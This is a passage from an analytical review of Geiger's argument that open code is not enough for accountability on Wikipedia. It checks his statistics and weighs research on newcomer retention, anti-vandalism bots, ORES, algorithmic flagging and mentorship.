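Geiger's argument doesn't justify keeping code secret. Openness can be necessary even if it isn't sufficient, and Geiger says that open code has many benefits. Wikipedia's public revision history let the professor find out who had written the awkward phrases. Nobody outside ShotSpotter can examine the company's data in that way. A company that took Geiger seriously would publish its code and also pay for the explanation and help that people need to use it, which costs more than secrecy.

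Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, had a similar aim when they set out ten limits of transparency. Some concern harm, such as exposing vulnerable people, while others closely fit Wikipedia. Transparency leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and decide what matters. People can also see inside a complex system without understanding it, because they usually have to interact with it to learn how it behaves. Ananny and Crawford wanted people to look across a system, at how its human and technical parts work together, and they treated each limit as a starting point for better accountability. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* took up that suggestion by proposing accounts of public-sector systems that different groups would find useful.

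Ananny and Crawford discuss many institutions, and in most of their examples secrecy, commercial power and technical complexity are hard to separate. Geiger studies a single case with little secrecy and simple code, so it is easier to see what the burden on individuals consists of, including the template that the professor would have had to type.

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) also criticises the black-box metaphor for presenting algorithms as self-contained things, independent of human perception and intervention. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) applies Burrell's three forms of opacity to open-source software, where public version histories name the author of every change. But if an AI tool wrote much of the code, it may be unclear whether the named developer wrote, edited or merely selected it. Geiger's fourth form of opacity would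 be useful here, because a reader would have to know the project's customs to tell what the name means.

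## Does other evidence from Wikipedia support the argument?

Most other research on Wikipedia concerns Geiger's modest claim that newcomers struggle with automated procedures, and less of it concerns the stronger claim that public code is not enough for accountability. Researchers usually track whether new editors stay, an imperfect measure of their difficulties because people also leave when they lose interest or have finished what they came to do.

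Geiger co-wrote several of the studies below, including the source of most of the article's statistics. They use different methods from the ethnography, but they aren't an independent check on it.

### Checking the article's statistics

According to Geiger, 70% of the pages that editors nominated for speedy deletion in 2011 were tagged within ten minutes of creation, and 25% were deleted within that time. By these figures, tagging saveMLAK after four minutes was ordinary, but deleting it after about five was unusually fast. The figures cover only nominated pages, some of which are spam that hardly anyone would want to keep longer. But saveMLAK was deleted because it didn't indicate its subject's importance, and this reason was more common than spam or vandalism, according to *Why Wikipedia articles are deleted* (2011), a blog post about research that Geiger took part in. The figures are also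 old, and by the time Halfaker and Geiger (2020) published *ORES*, the English-language edition no longer let new editors create articles directly.

Geiger also wrote that 25–35% of newcomers who made good contributions in 2003–2006 were still editing two months later, compared with about 10% in 2007–2009 and 5% in 2010. The original study, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), supports the overall decline. The share of good newcomers who kept editing for at least two months fell from 25.6% in the first half of 2006 to 11.7% a year later, and it never recovered. The 5% figure does not appear in the study's text, so Geiger may have read it off a graph.

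Another of the article's figures is wrong. Geiger wrote that by 2011, bots or people with semi-automated tools had reverted edits by about 40% of good newcomers. (Reverting an edit means restoring the page to how it was before.) In the original, the 40% is for 2010 and covers only good newcomers whose edits were reverted. In early 2007, 18.2% of good newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session. If that share had stayed the same, bots and tools would have reverted edits by about 7% of good newcomers in 2010.

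### Why did fewer good newcomers stay?

Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether Wikipedia was losing useful people or attracting worse ones. They took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedians looked at each newcomer's first session of editing, without seeing its date, and sorted the newcomers into four categories, from vandals to people who made valuable contributions. The raters often disagreed about the finer distinctions, but 93.6% of ratings matched the group's view on whether a newcomer was at least trying to help.

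The share of newcomers who were well-meaning fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, and then stayed fairly steady. The retention of well-meaning newcomers more than halved over the following year, so a decline in the quality of newcomers can't explain the drop. Over the same year, the share of them who had an edit from their first session reverted tripled from 6.1% to 18.2%. After reading these edits, Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most of the reverts came from misunderstandings about the community's norms. We would expect this if Geiger's argument is right, though it is only an impression.

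Halfaker and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying. If a bot or tool made the revert, the odds were a further 88% lower, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 99%. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the further reduction was about 50%, and this estimate was much more precise. But that sample includes vandals, whom the tools are partly meant to drive away.

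The study only partly separates automation from other causes. The tools arrived just as Wikipedians were becoming stricter for other reasons. In 2006 Jimmy Wales urged them to care more about quality than quantity, and a libel scandal had led to tougher rules on articles about living people. The regression also found a decline in retention over the years that it could not attribute to reverts or deletions. The tools were not assigned at random either. Their users probably pick out the edits that look worst, and the people who made those edits may have been more likely to leave anyway. Most of the tool-based reverts also involved a person's judgement, and fully automatic bots made the rest.

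There is good evidence that Wikipedia became worse at keeping useful newcomers, and fairly good evidence that reverts contributed. The evidence that software made the reverts more harmful is weaker.

### What an anti-vandalism bot does

Geiger's article mentions anti-vandalism bots only briefly, but any assessment of automation's drawbacks should also consider the benefits of these bots. ClueBot NG was the most active one on the English-language Wikipedia when Halfaker and colleagues wrote. It uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. According to the website reframetech, its examples are edits that people have already judged to be vandalism or acceptable, much like the spam filter in Burrell's example.

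A bot of this kind scores each saved edit for how likely it is to be vandalism. If the score is above a threshold its operators chose, the bot restores the previous version and leaves the author a prewritten warning. Otherwise, it does nothing, and people have to catch any vandalism themselves. Halfaker and colleagues reported that in 2012 ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, half of them within five seconds. Even so, it caught only the most blatant vandalism.

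A lot depends on the threshold. Halfaker and Geiger give test results for a different model, which scored edits to the English-language Wikipedia. Of the 19,445 edits in the test, 743 were damaging. The model flagged 412 of these and missed 331. It also flagged 713 harmless edits. These flags could be very useful to a volunteer, who would have 1,125 edits to check instead of 19,445. But a bot that reverted every flagged edit would undo more good edits than bad ones. Its operator would need a higher threshold, which would spare more good edits but let more damage through.

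ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*. While the bot was down, reverts took almost twice as long. A smaller share of edits was reverted at first, but people eventually undid the ones that had been missed. So the bot mainly made reverts faster, which meant fewer readers saw vandalism. It also saved volunteers a good deal of work.

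The outages are better evidence of cause and effect than the long-run decline in retention, because the bot stopped and started several times within a few months while little else about Wikipedia changed. But a slower revert could still drive a newcomer away, so the results are weak evidence of whether newcomers fared any better without the bot.

Few Wikipedians could seriously propose doing without such software. Halfaker and Geiger calculated that people reviewing ten edits a minute would need 483 hours of work a day to check every edit to all the language editions. A reasonably good model reduces this by 90%. Volunteers could spend some of the saved time teaching newcomers, although nothing obliges them to.

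### Do automatic flags treat newcomers more fairly?

People who review edits can't check everything, so they tend to look harder at edits by newcomers and people without accounts. They may therefore miss similar mistakes by established editors. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, tested whether automatic flags reduce this bias.

They studied RCFilters, which highlights recent edits that a machine-learning model scores as likely to be damaging, on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The thresholds for highlighting are somewhat arbitrary. Edits that score just above a threshold are much like those just below it, except that reviewers see a flag on them. Comparing the two groups therefore gives a good estimate of the flag's effect.

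Reviewers were more likely to revert flagged edits, and the increase was especially large for established editors. Flags therefore narrowed the gap in treatment between newcomers and established editors, but largely because reviewers reverted more of the established editors' edits. Newcomers whose edits were flagged were no better off. Other editors were also less likely to undo reverts of flagged edits, perhaps because these reverts were better justified or because people defer to the flag.

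TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe the relationship between flags and fairness as "complex and contingent", but their results count against the view that automation on Wikipedia always favours veteran editors.

### Does it help to have somebody to ask?

If an organisation's culture is the hardest thing to learn, newcomers should benefit from contact with people who know it. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. The English-language Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor, more or less at random. Zhou and colleagues studied the first questions that 34,073 newcomers sent to their mentors between 2021 and 2026. About a quarter of these questions never got a reply. The study compared newcomers who got a reply with those who didn't, within groups similar on 164 characteristics, including their editing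 history and the text of the question.

In the two weeks after a reply, 22% of newcomers edited an article, compared with an estimated 20% if they had not received one. This small effect is about half as large if the two weeks start at the same moment for both groups. Replies to questions about rules and norms increased the share who edited by 3.4 percentage points, and replies to specific how-to questions increased it by 2.4 points. Newcomers who didn't know what to work on got no detectable benefit.

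These results come close to testing Geiger's distinction between learning a culture and learning a technique. Help with norms seems at least as useful as technical help, though the difference between 3.4 and 2.4 points is small and could be due to chance. The study was not a randomised trial, so mentors may have answered newcomers who were more promising in ways the 164 characteristics don't capture. Everyone in the study had also found a mentor's question box, so they were luckier or more persistent than some newcomers.

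Zhou and colleagues also summarise several earlier experiments:

- The Teahouse is a friendly question-and-answer space for new editors, which Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Tea & Sympathy*. In a later randomised evaluation, newcomers who received an invitation to it were more likely to keep editing.
- The Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game, did not significantly increase contributions.
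- The Newcomer Homepage offers learning materials and suggested tasks. The experiment in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) covered 244,060 newcomers on 27 Wikipedias. Slightly more of them made a first edit, but the page had no effect on retention, productivity or the quality of edits. The experiment left out the mentors.
- On the German-language Wikipedia, a purely symbolic award increased the share of newcomers who were active the following month from 35% to 42%, and a difference persisted over the next year.

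The first three results fit Geiger's argument well, since contact with people helped newcomers stay while a tutorial and a page of materials did not. The award is harder to explain, because it taught newcomers nothing about templates or deletion, yet had an effect several times larger than a mentor's reply. Perhaps many newcomers stay because somebody noticed them, whether or not they understand Wikipedia any better. If so, retention is a poor measure of how well people understand the system.

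### Can newcomers get an answer?

Some less familiar results from Halfaker and colleagues are more directly relevant to accountability. Wikipedians encourage an editor whose change has been undone to discuss it on the article's talk page. Halfaker and colleagues found cases in which a newcomer had done this, and checked whether the person who had undone the change wrote on the same page within a week.

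Editors who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, down from a peak of 67% in 2005. Editors who used Twinkle, the tool from the saveMLAK episode, replied almost as often, at 53%. But editors who used Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits for a person to approve or reject with a single click each, replied only 7% of the time. None of the major bots could reply, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after an automated revert, some of them more than once.

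Automation alone can't explain the gap between Twinkle and Huggle, since both are semi-automated. Huggle's design encourages people to move straight on to the next edit. Its users may also deal with more vandals, whose complaints deserve less attention, though Halfaker and colleagues tried to exclude talk-page vandalism. In either case, a newcomer would not have got a reply by reading Huggle's code.

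Changing a system on Wikipedia often means changing the rules that the software supports. Wikipedians accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Editors were also more likely to reject newer editors' changes to existing rules. An established encyclopedia probably needs fewer new rules, and some of the rejected changes were no doubt poor, but these results match Geiger's suspicion that the system is more negotiable for veterans. *Why Wikipedia articles are deleted* likewise reported that a fairly small group of longstanding users did much of the work in deletion.

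### ORES and the people who could change it

ORES, a public service that scored edits and articles, was an attempt to give more people influence over Wikipedia's machine learning. The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced it with Lift Wing. Halfaker led the development of ORES, so he was describing his own work in the account he wrote with Geiger.

By their count, only three projects in Wikipedia's first 15 years had run machine-learning classifiers on live edits across a whole language edition. The engineers who built such a system typically also chose its training data, checked its predictions and designed the tool that used them. ORES separated these jobs. Volunteers from a language edition could ask for a model, help define what it should predict, and label examples for it. The ORES team built and ran the model, usually with the volunteers' help. Anyone could then request scores, look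 for mistakes, or build a tool or bot that used the scores in ways the team had not considered. By 2020, ORES had 110 classifiers for 44 languages.

On the Italian-language Wikipedia, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page for reporting good edits that the vandalism model had wrongly flagged. Within hours, volunteers noticed that many of these edits corrected forms of the verb "to have". "Ha" means "has" in Italian, but the model treated it as laughter, which it counted as a sign of a bad edit. The team removed "ha" from the model's list of informal words for Italian, and the new version was clearly better. The volunteers needed to know Italian and have experience reviewing edits, but they didn't need to read any code.

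Things went worse on the Spanish-language Wikipedia, where a volunteer built PatruBOT to automatically revert any edit with an ORES score above a certain threshold, and set the threshold far too low. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES didn't like their edits, and the team couldn't make sense of the complaints until somebody told them about the bot. Spanish-speaking volunteers then used public pages to review its reverts and agreed that it made too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked it. Its successor, SeroBOT, uses a higher threshold.

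PatruBOT is some of the best evidence for Geiger's stronger claim. The affected editors complained to the wrong people, and even the experts who ran the model did not know at first which program was responsible. But open code helped once these experts knew where to look, because they found the problem by inspecting the bot. The community could also stop the bot without permission from the Foundation.

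ORES still left much of the power with people who had skill and time. Its team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers at once, and no model could go live without the team's approval. Some models needed tens of thousands of labelled examples. Anyone who wanted a new tool or bot had to program it or find somebody who could. Halfaker and Geiger point out that free time and technical expertise are unevenly distributed, and that this had long affected which tools existed. Almost all the early tools were made by or for people who fought vandalism, while tools for mentoring newcomers lagged well behind.
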